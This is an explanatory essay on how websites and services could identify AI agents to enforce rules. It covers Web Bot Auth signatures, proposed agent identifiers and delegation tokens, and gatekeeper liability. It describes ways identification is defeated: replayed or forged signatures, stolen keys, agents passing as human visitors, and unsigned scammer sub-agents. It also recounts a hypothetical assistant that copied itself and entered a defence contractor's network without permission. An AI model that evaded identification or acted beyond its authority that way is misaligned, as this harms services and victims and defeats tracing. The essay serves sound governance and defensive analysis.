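# Identifying AI Agents at the Websites and Tools They Call, as a Way to Enforce Rules

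## What a service can know about the agent that calls it

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal someone has set. Most of those actions are requests to computers that other people run. For example, an agent might read a web page, fill in a form, query a database through a programming interface, or make a payment. *Service* here means whatever receives the request, whether a website, a programming interface, a tool server or a payment system.

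Agent identification covers the technical and legal means by which a service can learn which agent is calling and who is responsible for it. In the strict sense, identification means saying who is calling, and authentication means proving it. Websites first wanted both so they could manage crawlers and fraud. Both also matter to regulators, because a service that knows its callers can refuse them, log them or help trace them. A government might then enforce rules on agents without finding every person who builds one.

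### One request and the people behind it

Suppose a company of four people sells an AI agent that books restaurant tables. The company pays a large AI developer for access to a language model instead of training its own. It wrote the model's instructions, connected the model to a web browser and rented a server from a cloud company. A customer asks the agent for a table for six on Friday. The agent requests the booking page from a restaurant's website, reads it, and sends a second request with the booking form's name, telephone number and time filled in.

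| Party | Part in the booking | Trace in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model | Usually none |
| Builder | Assembled the agent from model, instructions and tools | None, unless the builder adds a name |
| Operator | Runs the agent; a court or regulator could hold it responsible | None, unless the operator adds a name |
| User | Asked for the table | Whatever the agent typed into the form |
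| Hosting company | Rents out the server | The network address |

The builder and the operator are the same company here, but they don't have to be. If the four people sold their software to a hotel chain, the chain would run it and become the operator. A hobbyist who builds an agent for private use on a laptop is the builder, operator and user, and the agent's network address is that of an ordinary home broadband connection.

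Cloudflare is a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers stand in front of many websites and can filter their traffic. Its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) sorts the signals a server receives into three groups. Some are unavoidable, such as the network address and the technical details of the encrypted connection. The client volunteers others, such as a description of its software or a password. The server observes the rest, such as the time the request arrived. None of this has to include the name of a model, a company or a person, because web clients do not authenticate themselves by default. The server also cannot detect what happens to the page after sending it, such as whether a person reads it or a program stores it for some other purpose.

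### Older ways of recognising a caller

Every browser and most crawlers send a User-Agent string, a line of text that describes the software making the request. The client writes this string itself, so any client can copy another's, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. An agent can also send a browser's string without any intent to deceive, because an agent that drives an ordinary copy of Chrome sends Chrome's usual string unless someone changes it.

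The network address, or IP address, is harder to fake, because the reply has to reach it. But it identifies a connection and reveals little about who is using it. Cloud companies share address ranges among their customers and reassign them over time, and Rijo estimates that a list of approved addresses is out of date within a week. If the restaurant blocks the booking company's address today, it may be blocking someone else next month. Many people can also use one address at once. In Cloudflare's example, a site that allows each client ten requests a second might have to allow a hundred from an address that a virtual private network (VPN) uses. Even the address's country is a poor clue to where a bot's operator lives. More than 90% of requests from Gibraltar count as automated, which TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) attributes more to hosting, routing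 and VPNs than to bot operators living there.

The domain name system (DNS) normally turns a name into an address. A reverse DNS lookup turns an address into a name, and a careful site then checks that the name leads back to the same address. This works well for a company like Google, which controls both its addresses and its names, and Google still advises sites to use these checks by default. For the four-person company, the lookup would probably return the cloud company's name. Each site would also have to maintain its own list of trusted names, which is manageable for a dozen search engines but hardly for a hundred thousand small operators.

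A service can instead give each caller a secret key to send with every request. Programming interfaces have long worked this way, and it suits parties who already have an account with each other. It scales badly beyond that, because a thousand operators calling a thousand services would need a million separate keys, each of which could leak from either end. The restaurant has never heard of the booking company, so the company has no key to send.

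Many sites also publish robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of the site automated clients should not access. The file works only if a client fetches it and chooses to comply, and it does not block clients that ignore it.

*Web Bot Auth* (Nottingham, 2025) is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It found "limitations and deficiencies" in IP addresses, User-Agent strings and reverse DNS as ways to identify bots, and described engineers as converging on cryptography to replace them.

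### Signatures, and where sites check them

Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for automated web requests, uses public-key signatures. An operator generates two mathematically related keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but cannot use that key to make a new signature. An operator can use the same key pair with every site, so a thousand operators calling a thousand sites need a thousand key pairs instead of a million shared secrets. Sites that check signatures also hold no secret that a thief could use to impersonate the caller.

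A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the request, but not who they are, whether the company they claim to represent exists, or which customer the request is for. To identify the signer, someone has to connect the key to a name. A missing signature shows almost nothing, because the request may come from a person with a browser, an old crawler, an agent whose operator has never heard of signing, or an agent that is concealing what it is.

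Few restaurants will write software to check signatures, but a reverse proxy can check them instead. This is a server that receives the requests sent to a website and passes on those it accepts. A CDN runs such proxies for many sites. According to Rijo, most deployments of Web Bot Auth check signatures at such a proxy, so each site doesn't have to fetch keys. As a result, the policy of a single CDN company can decide which agents reach a large part of the web.

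### How much of the traffic is automated

More than half the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare is now automated, and agents are its fastest-growing part, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published on 30 September. The automated share depends on which requests are counted. PPC Land (2026) reported a Cloudflare figure of 57.4% for the week to 5 June, but that covers only requests for HTML, the basic files of web pages. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), also using Cloudflare data, gives 35.49% of all web requests for the third quarter of 2026. The figure for all requests is probably lower because a person's browser fetches dozens of images and scripts along with each page, while many crawlers fetch only the page. Thales (2026), a security company with its own sample of traffic, found that 53% was automated in 2025,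 with 40 percentage points from bots it classed as bad and 13 from benign ones.

These figures do not count agents. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, which includes search engines and scrapers that don't use a language model. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises data from the security firm HUMAN Security, in which agents made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, after growing nearly eightyfold in a year. At that rate, the share has probably risen a lot since then. Counting requests can also exaggerate the number of agents, because one question to a research agent may trigger about 20 searches, according to an engineer in IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026).

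Mistaking agents for humans matters more for enforcement than the reverse error. Detection systems count traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern, and agents that imitate human browsing routinely get past them, as Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*. They are counted as human, so nobody knows how many agents there are, and the uncounted ones are those a regulator would most want to find.

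### Applying a rule where agents must pass

A legislature can start governing agents by regulating the developers who train the models, since they are few and easy to find. But these rules may fail to address much of what goes wrong later, because an agent's builder picks its tools and its operator decides what it may spend and whom it may contact. Builders can be numerous, small and abroad, and a developer may not know about a builder who downloaded a model with public weights.

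Most of their agents still need other people's services. That makes the service a possible enforcement hook, meaning a point that regulated conduct must pass through, where an authority can apply a rule without reaching each actor separately. Legal scholars have studied this arrangement for decades. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the name gatekeeper liability to the legal liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. The article discusses accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, extended the analysis to internet companies and set out Kraakman's four criteria for judging whether such liability makes sense.

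The test for making a service police its callers is demanding: the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper duties are hard to justify because their advocates have to show an advantage over simply holding the wrongdoer liable. An identifier that leads reliably to an agent's operator makes it easier to penalize the operator directly, which weakens the case for requiring the service to act as gatekeeper. The case for refusing an agent is strongest where the operator is out of reach or could never pay for the harm.

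Private incentives to act must also be missing or too weak. Services already have reasons to block buyers with stolen cards and scrapers that cost them money. They have much less reason to turn away an agent that pays its bill but harms somebody else. An analyst Osmonbekov interviewed expects that no business owner will want to be cut off from agents as a new class of customer.

The gatekeeper must also be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers. Agents make this condition the hardest to meet. An operator whose agent is refused by one site can try a competitor, or remove the identifier so the agent passes for a person. Enforcement through a gatekeeper also fails if the harmful act doesn't need one. Zittrain describes how newer file-sharing software eliminated the central websites that courts could once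 shut down.

Finally, legal rules must be able to get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Checking a signature takes much less work than judging whether a booking is honest. This difference fits Kraakman's distinction between bouncers, who turn away parties on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know their clients well and watch over what they do. A website that sees only two requests from an agent it doesn't know can act as a bouncer at most.

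Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties, which can be large. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which bot-detection systems wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic. Cloudflare expects more sites to require an account before showing any content if present methods stop working. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that the traditional theory treats people who must pass the gatekeeper purely as sources of misconduct and pays little attention to their rights. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, sees private enforcement as a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a poor design would create broad, unaccountable authority. Both concerns apply with some force to a CDN that filters agents for a large share of the web.

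### Five conditions and three powers

A rule on agents can work at the service only if five conditions are met. The following sections apply these conditions to each case.

1. **The service can tell that an agent is calling.** Otherwise a rule about agents has nothing to attach to, or else it falls on human visitors as well.
2. **The service can verify the agent's identifier.** A name that anyone can copy fails this condition.
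3. **Someone can link the identifier to a responsible party.** That normally means an operator whom a court or regulator can reach. A key with no known owner does not meet it, however sound the cryptography.
4. **The service can refuse callers that lack an acceptable identifier.** This takes the technical means, a willingness to lose the traffic and, if the operator objects, the legal right.
5. **The service keeps records that allow tracing.** They have to last until someone discovers the harm, and contain enough to pick out one agent's actions.

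The fourth condition depends heavily on the first, because a site that cannot tell an unsigned agent from a person must either let both in or demand proof from everyone.

In the booking example, the restaurant has almost none of this. It may suspect automation from the address. Its log has a time and a User-Agent string, and the name in the booking form could be anyone's.

The conditions support three powers that are easy to confuse: refusing, logging and tracing. Refusing takes place before the harm and does not require a name. The restaurant could turn away every address that belongs to a cloud company, and it would stop the booking agent without learning whose agent it was. (It would also stop some customers who use a VPN.)

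Most web servers already log requests, but logging alone does not prevent any action. Logging also differs from attribution, which means linking a logged action to the operator or user responsible for it. If a thousand log entries share one verified key, the service can tell that the same key-holder was at work each time, but not who the key-holder was.

Tracing an agent's user starts from the service's log and usually depends on records that others hold. Suppose the restaurant discovers that one agent booked forty tables for guests who never came. The restaurant's log shows an address that belongs to the cloud company. The cloud company's customer records identify the four-person firm, whose logs may show which user gave the instruction. The cloud company may well insist on a court order before it names a customer, and either company may have deleted its records by then. A verified identifier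 with a registered operator would let the restaurant go straight to the firm, but the restaurant would still need the firm's help to find the user.

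## Research proposals for agent identifiers

A restaurant's website has no reliable way to identify the agent making a booking, so researchers have proposed identifiers for agents. Four papers from 2024 and 2025 argue most directly for using them in governance. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, worked on all four, but they attach the identifier to different things.

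### Outputs, instances, people and permissions

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes marking an agent's outputs. In an API request, the mark could be as simple as an extra header line. An "agent card" could add details such as the agent's tools and goals, safety test results for the underlying system, and the names of its user and developers. The paper leaves open whether the mark should identify a particular agent or only show that some agent was involved. A mark that shows only that an agent was involved would let a restaurant, for example, apply separate rules to agents, but it would not help to trace a particular one.

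*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for a narrower target, the *instance*, which is one user's run of an AI system, with its own history of inputs and outputs. A chat session is an instance, and so is one customer's booking agent. Thousands of instances may share a model and still behave differently, because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one. The deployer, meaning an operator that runs AI systems for other people, would issue the identifiers.

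An instance number does not have to be traceable to a person, so Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) added *identity binding* in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Someone first authenticates a person or company, then links that identity to the agent or its actions. The paper compares this to number plates and vehicle registries. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when needed, much as internet providers share subscriber details in a criminal investigation.

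In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed a design based on the user's permission. It extends the login standards that let people use a Google account on other companies' websites. The company that vouches for the login is called an OpenID Provider. The user logs in with the provider, registers the agent there, and signs a delegation token that states what the agent may do and until when. This token refers to two others, one describing the user and one describing the agent, so a thief cannot simply attach it to a different agent. A service that trusts the provider can check all three tokens.

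| Proposal | Identifier attaches to | Information that travels with it | Who issues it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Visibility into AI Agents* | An agent's outputs | Optional agent card | Deployer, with the developer's help | Services and other parties to the interaction |
| *IDs for AI Systems* | One running instance | System documentation, past incidents, links to parent and child instances | Deployer | Services, users and other agents |
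| *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | An instance, which can be bound to a person or company | Certificates about the agent, and sometimes a bound identity | Left open; could include deployers, auditors and intermediaries | Anyone dealing with the agent |
| *Authenticated Delegation* | The user, the agent and the permission between them | Scope, expiry date, details of user and agent | The provider vouches for the user; the user signs the delegation | The service, through the provider |

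The delegation design most clearly links an agent to a responsible party, but it protects privacy the least. South and colleagues acknowledge that the provider could track a person's agents across services. Verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the holder presents directly, would prevent much of this tracking, though the software for them is less mature.

A signed permission also has a legal advantage. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for what someone else does in their name if an outsider would reasonably think they had authorised it. With a delegation token, the restaurant could check the authorisation instead of judging by appearances.

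Later proposals mostly work out the details. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) specifies standard fields for agent identity and delegation chains. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) ties a persistent identifier to the agent's model version and configuration, and requires it in every audit log entry. The logging requirement relates to the fifth condition, records that allow tracing, which the earlier papers treat more loosely.

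### One instance that causes harm

Suppose the four-person company issues an ID for each customer's booking agent. One agent malfunctions and keeps booking tables at restaurants across the city. An affected restaurant could use the ID like this:

1. Each booking request arrives with the ID and the company's signature. The restaurant's software checks the signature and stores the ID with the booking.
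2. The guests never come. The restaurant searches its records and finds that forty empty tables share one instance number, while the company's other customers turned up as usual.
3. It blocks that instance and continues to accept the others.
4. It reports the ID to the company, which receives the same ID from several other restaurants.
5. The company looks up the customer in its own records, stops the agent and tells the customer. If the restaurant wants compensation and the company won't name the customer, it may need a court order.

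*IDs for AI Systems* describes a scenario in which an agent disrupts many services at once. Existing tools would only partly solve the problem. For example, a restaurant that had issued the agent an access key could revoke it, but the key would not link that restaurant's complaint to another's. Blocking the network address could shut out all customers of the company running the agent.

The check in step 1 has to stop three attacks. Someone could alter the ID on its way to the restaurant, forge an ID in the company's name, or copy a genuine ID onto a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest ordinary web encryption against alteration, digital signatures against forgery, and a cryptographic link between the ID and each output against copying. Even then, the restaurant has to trust that the company filled in the ID correctly, a problem the researchers set aside.

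IDs are less certain to help against a deliberate criminal. The same paper describes a hypothetical scammer whose agent creates sub-agents with several deployers and has each sub-agent telephone victims. Links from each sub-agent to its parent would tie the calls to one source. The paper concedes that police might find that source anyway through network addresses and internet providers, so IDs might only save time. The scammer could also run the agents without a deployer and leave out the IDs. To prevent this, the telephone company would have to refuse agents without IDs, which raises the question of whether services would want to.

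### Adoption without a legal duty

The case for voluntary adoption begins with the service's interest in identifying agents. A service that can identify an agent can block it after trouble, report it, and perhaps recover its losses. Because this makes identified agents safer customers, the service offers them better terms, such as higher request limits or an interface designed for software. Users find that agents with identifiers get more done, so builders add identifiers to keep those users. As identifiers spread, the service loses less business by refusing agents without them. Eventually most agents carry identifiers without a law requiring them.

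HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, is a precedent for widespread adoption without central enforcement. Browsers warned visitors away from sites that lacked it, and a non-profit called Let's Encrypt gave out the necessary certificates for free. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a less encouraging precedent. The protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks does not verify the routes they announce. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide, but adoption of a verifiable version has still been slow.

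The difference may be who could apply pressure. A few browser makers could make millions of websites look unsafe, but no comparable group stood between the networks and their customers. Agent identifiers fall somewhere between these cases, because there are many services but many of them rely on a few CDNs and payment companies.

A restaurant has good reason not to be the first to require agent identifiers, even if it would gain from requiring them once they are common. Suppose 100 agents ask it for tables. Two are fraudulent and would cost it $150 each, and each of the others would bring $20 of profit. If 95 agents have no identifier, including the two fraudulent ones, refusing all 95 loses $1,860 of profit from honest agents and saves $300. If only five have none, again including the fraudulent ones, refusing them loses $60 and saves the same $300.

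If the $150 falls on somebody else, a service loses money by refusing agents without IDs in both cases, however common IDs become. A bulk email company is in roughly this position, since it earns a fee for each message while strangers receive the scams. The argument for voluntary adoption fails for such services, which are among those a regulator would care about most. *IDs for AI Systems* allows for government mandates in highly consequential services, such as large financial transactions. For the experimental stage, it recommends that services still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with lower request limits. That is sensible while IDs are rare, but it also weakens the pressure to adopt them.

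Some services lose from open access. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cloudflare figure from mid-2025 that Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back to a site. Publishers in that position have a reason to tell crawlers apart, though they mainly want payment. Bandara and colleagues think an agent should inherit the access rights of the person it represents. They propose that agents declare their identity, user and purpose in request headers, and that sites limit request rates instead of blocking agents. Unless something verifies those headers, any client could copy them, as with the User-Agent string.

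Builders and users may not cooperate either. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) conclude that voluntary adoption will not be enough, because everyone who makes or uses an agent risks liability for it and so would prefer, other things being equal, that its actions be hard to trace. An honest operator might still accept that risk in return for better access, but one planning fraud would accept it only if there were no other way to get access.

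Identifiers could also attract untrustworthy callers if nobody checks what they certify. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and often skipped the checks it advertised. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, who found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

None of the four proposals tests the adoption argument with data. I think the argument holds for services that bad agents harm directly, once a larger company has moved identifiers past the early stage of adoption.

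### Copies, mergers and the number of agents

An instance ID assumes that someone can tell where one instance stops and another starts. Arbel and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which it is unclear how many agents there were. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because some agent had been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and no company or program claims the agent named in the record.

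*IDs for AI Systems* proposes linking the IDs of related instances. If a user splits one session into two, each branch gets a new ID and a link to the original. If two instances merge, the result gets its own ID and links to both. A saved session keeps its ID when the user reopens it. Some links can be missing, because a user can paste an old conversation into a new session, and a deployer may not notice when a user combines its instances with those of another company.

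How much this matters depends on what the law is trying to do. Arbel and colleagues call the link from an AI's action to a human *thin identity*. A restaurant that wants compensation needs only this link. It doesn't have to decide whether the assistant and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen, as long as every ID leads to the same customer. Blocking is harder, because an agent that can make another copy can also get another ID. A block or a booking limit would have to apply to the customer, or to the assistant and all its copies.

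*Thick identity* means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. The authors think this is necessary because even careful people cannot foresee or supervise every decision their agents make. They propose the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official actions would need a digital certificate, which the AI manager could share with subordinate agents in limited form. Because a careless manager could lose the company's money and computing power, the authors expect it to share control only with agents that have the same goals.

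With an A-corp, a service would check a certificate, which is easier than settling questions about the agent's mind. This works best when the agent needs legal recognition, such as to sign a contract or borrow money. An agent that breaks into a network doesn't need it and can leave the certificate out. The law would then treat the A-corp as having done nothing, and the victim would still have to search logs to trace the agent.

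### A simulated identity system

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) both designs a system of identity checks and measures how well they stop attacks. Each organisation runs a certificate authority, which signs statements linking an agent's key to that organisation. Organisations agree to accept each other's certificates. When a request arrives from outside, the receiving organisation checks the signature and certificate, then checks whether the agent's model, tools and instructions match an approved version. The system also checks each database read or write and keeps a signed log of what it allowed.

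The simulation included eight organisations, each with a team of five agents. The security tests ran between two of the organisations, using 14 kinds of attack and five language models. With every check on, the share of attacks contained rose from 43% to 84%. For the 11 attacks evaluated the same way throughout, it rose from 40% to 80%. The checks added about 174 microseconds per request.

| Attack | Stopped before the relevant check | Stopped with it |
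|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from an unrecognised authority | 56% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organisation, after revocation | 37% | 93% |
| Agent's instructions replaced | 27% | 100% |
| Different model swapped in | 0% | 100% |

Most of the first column reflects models that happened to refuse a harmful request. Models differed a good deal in what they refused, so Nguyen and Husain have a fair case for putting the checks outside the model.

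Some results in the second column mainly confirm that the software works as designed, since a program that checks expiry dates will catch expired certificates. The overall 84% also depends on the choice of attacks. More seriously, the simulation ran in a single process, and the check on the agent's model compared values held there. In real use, the caller's organisation would have to report what its agent was running, and it could lie. The 100% for swapped models therefore shows only that the system detects a mismatch when the report is true.

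A simulation like this can show that the checks work together, how much computing time they take, and which attacks get past them. It can't show whether organisations would join, whether they would vet the agents they certify, or how attackers would adapt. It also assumes a closed group. A member can refuse every caller without a certificate because all legitimate callers have one, whereas a restaurant's website has to admit people with ordinary browsers.

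### What credentials leave unsettled

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources and found five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. The gaps are in checking what an agent intends, assigning responsibility when agents delegate to other agents, keeping an agent's identity intact, making governance visible and enforceable, and keeping the whole arrangement running day to day. Otsuka et al. believe that engineering alone will not close them.

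The intent gap arises because the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do. This matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to trust an agent with its accounts, but less for tracing. A number plate helps the police find a car's owner even though it doesn't predict how someone will drive.

Delegation is the more serious gap for enforcement. Suppose a customer's assistant asks a travel agent program to book dinner, and that program passes the booking to a third agent. The restaurant deals only with the third agent. To trace the booking to the customer, it needs proof of each handover and proof that no agent in the chain gained powers the customer never gave. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying such a chain. They rated only one of the ten standards and guidance documents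 they assessed as ready for production use, and it identifies running software but does not cover what that software is allowed to do.

Ordinary practice is further behind. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, the service cannot tell them apart in its log, and the operator may not be able to either. Even a complete trace would not settle who is liable, because the review found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

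## Web Bot Auth: how an agent signs its requests

Engineers designed Web Bot Auth for websites that have no prior agreement with the companies whose agents visit them, such as a restaurant's website. Organisations in a closed group, by contrast, can agree in advance whose certificates to accept. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted on 1 September 2026. It is meant to let a site recognise a caller it has dealt with before and, if useful, connect that caller to a domain name, without either side contacting the other to arrange this in advance.

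Web Bot Auth builds on RFC 9421, a 2024 IETF standard for signing chosen parts of a web message. RFC 9421 does not specify which parts to sign or where the recipient finds the key. Web Bot Auth specifies enough of these details for a site to check a signature from an unfamiliar agent.

### One signed request

Suppose the company that sells the booking agent owns the domain booker.example. Before the agent visits any site, the company generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a *key directory*, a small file at a fixed path on its domain.

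At 18:00 the agent requests the booking page from restaurant.example. The company's software adds three headers, which are labelled lines sent with a web request. Signature-Agent gives the company's domain, where the site can find the key directory. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, along with some settings. Signature contains the signature itself.

| Item in Signature-Input | Value in the example | Purpose |
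|---|---|---|
| @authority | restaurant.example | Ties the signature to one site |
| signature-agent | booker.example | Prevents anyone from changing the named signer |
| created | 18:00:00 | Gives the time of signing |
| expires | 18:01:00 | Gives the time after which the site should reject the signature |
| keyid | A code computed from the public key | Tells the site which key to use |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Separates these signatures from those for other purposes |

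The software writes these items as a few lines of text in a fixed format and signs that text with the private key. The site rebuilds the text from the request it received. If anyone has changed the domain, the times or the name of the signer in transit, the text will differ and the signature will not verify.

The restaurant's server, or a proxy in front of it, then checks the request:

1. It reads the three headers and looks for the web-bot-auth tag.
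2. It looks for the company's key in its stored copy of the directory at booker.example. If it has no copy, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file came from that domain.
3. It selects the key that matches the keyid.
4. It rebuilds the signed text and uses the public key to check the signature.
5. It checks that the signature has not expired.

Meunier and Major distinguish three results of checking a signature. A *verified* signature passes every check, and an *invalid* one fails at least one. A signature is *unverified* if the site lacks the information to judge it, perhaps because the company's web server is down. They advise sites to treat an unverified signature as one clue among others and to keep using their existing bot detection. If a request has no signature, the site can answer with an error message that asks for one.

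The site must look up the domain and the key together in step 2. Otherwise, a fraudster could publish a key at fraud.example and get the restaurant's server to store it by sending one properly signed request. The fraudster could then sign a second request with the same key but name booker.example as the signer. If the server searched its stored keys by keyid alone, it would find a match and attribute the request to the booking company. The company could not detect or prevent this, because the server would never fetch the company's directory.

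After a successful check, the restaurant can add a useful entry to its log:

| Log field | Unsigned request | Verified request |
|---|---|---|
| Time and page | 18:00:02, booking page | 18:00:02, booking page |
| Network address | An address at a cloud company | An address at a cloud company |
| User-Agent string | Chrome | Chrome |
| Signer | Blank | Key directory at booker.example, with the keyid |

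The signer's entry stays the same when the company moves to another cloud provider. It also stays the same when the company changes its key, because the identifier is the address of the directory. The company publishes the new key beside the old one for a while and then removes the old one. By searching for this entry, the restaurant could find all forty bookings for guests who never came, even if each had arrived from a different network address. The search would also return the bookings of the company's honest customers, since the standard signature has no field for a particular instance or user.

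### Copied signatures and stolen keys

Anyone who gets a copy of a signed request can send it again until the signature expires. Encryption hides the request from strangers on the network, but it could still leak from a server's log or an intermediary.

In the example above, the agent signs only the minimum, so the signature covers the restaurant's domain but not the page or the booking details. A thief who steals the headers ten seconds after signing could attach them to a new fake booking every ten seconds. The restaurant would verify 8,639 fake bookings as the company's if the signature lasted 24 hours, the longest period Meunier and Major recommend, and five if it lasted one minute. The signature in their sample request lasts a little over three hours. The thief could not use the headers at another restaurant, because the signed text includes the domain.

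According to Rijo, Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, because it does not check whether it has already seen a signature. A site can catch exact copies of a signature by requiring a *nonce*, a random value that it accepts only once. But the site then has to remember every recent nonce across all its servers, and Meunier and Major let each site decide whether to require one.

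An agent can also sign more of the request, including the page and the type of action, so that a thief can't reuse the signature on a request for the menu to make a booking. To protect the details typed into a form, the agent also signs a digest, a short code computed from the form's contents. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated clients only fetch pages. But some agents place orders or submit forms, and their requests are the most likely to harm somebody.

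This affects what the restaurant can prove later. Its log may contain a verified signature next to a booking for six, but if the signature covers only the domain, the company can claim that somebody copied it from another request. A signature over the action, page and digest would be stronger evidence. The restaurant would also have to keep the signed text, the signature and the public key, because the company will eventually remove old keys from its directory.

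Christopher Patton of Cloudflare and Jonathan Hoyland have questioned whether RFC 9421 signatures are secure enough for this use. They propose tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection.

A thief with the private key can do more damage, because they can sign new, freshly dated requests to any site. The company can only respond by removing the key from its directory and publishing another. Sites work from stored copies of the directory, so they may accept the stolen key until they refresh their copies. In Meunier and Major's example, a site may keep a copy for one day.

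If the restaurant fetches the directory at 09:00 on Monday and the company removes the stolen key at 10:00, the restaurant might not fetch the directory again until 09:00 on Tuesday. It would then accept the thief's requests as the company's for 23 hours. If many sites each fetched the directory once a day, at evenly spread times, half would still accept the key twelve hours after its removal.

The draft defines no revocation, so the company can't cancel a key before sites refresh their copies, and the company has no channel for warning those sites. Meunier and Major say that short signature lifetimes are the only control that works faster than waiting for the refresh. Short lifetimes help against copied signatures, but someone who holds the private key can keep making new ones.

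The company could tell sites to keep the directory for only five minutes. A busy site would then fetch it up to 288 times a day. This might still not stop a thief who can also take the company's server offline, because a site must not discard a stored key over a failed fetch alone. Meunier and Major included that rule so that an ordinary outage would not cancel an honest operator's keys everywhere.

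### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the named address signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol therefore provides a verifiable identifier, the second condition, but not a link to a responsible party, the third.

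In the booking example, the signature leads to a domain name. A regulator would then have to ask the company that registered or hosts the domain who its customer is, and the answer might be false or held in another country's records. The draft also lets operators publish keys at addresses other than the fixed path. If the address is a customer's page on a shared hosting platform, the domain identifies the platform and may reveal nothing about the customer.

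Agents that run on rented infrastructure raise the same problem. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs its browser traffic with Amazon's key, so the restaurant can recognise Amazon's service but needs Amazon's help to find the operator. Rijo reports that Amazon plans separate keys for customers.

The protocol allows several signatures on one request. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent uses a remote browser. The agent signs the request, then the browser service signs it again, covering the agent's signature. The signatures show that the request passed through both, but not that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it. Unlike the delegation tokens that South and colleagues proposed, they do not convey permission.

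The protocol deliberately does not identify the user. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to an individual, because sites could use them to track that person. A site therefore needs another way to block one abusive customer of a large assistant. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) notes that agents act for millions of people but only the intermediary is visible to the server. One answer, reported in Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), is a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent.

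An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". Signatures therefore work better for approving agents than for banning them. An operator on a restaurant's approved list has a reason to keep its address and protect its reputation, but a banned operator can cheaply buy another domain or stop signing.

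Meunier and Major also write that an unsigned request is no evidence about its sender, and they let the site decide whether to admit it. This is in tension with the first reason they give for having agents identify themselves, which is "regulatory compliance requiring transparency of automated systems". They don't name a regulation. If a law required agents to declare themselves, an operator could comply by signing its requests, and services could check that nobody else was using its name. But the regulator would also want to find agents that broke the law by not signing, and the protocol gives sites no way to distinguish them from human visitors.

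### A late standard and a disputed purpose

Cloudflare's Thibault Meunier had written most of the basic design by spring 2025. A version of Meunier (2025), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, dates from 7 May. On 15 May, Meunier (2025) presented two drafts, one on the signatures and one on the key directory, to the IETF's group for web protocols. Major later joined as an author, and the two drafts became one.

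The IETF set up an exploratory group in June 2025 and approved its charter on 23 October. The charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, covers access to websites meant mainly for people. AI agents that fetch or use content for a user are included, along with search crawlers and archivers. Several things that enforcement would need are outside its scope:

- authenticating the agent's user
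- authenticating access to programming interfaces and to other agents
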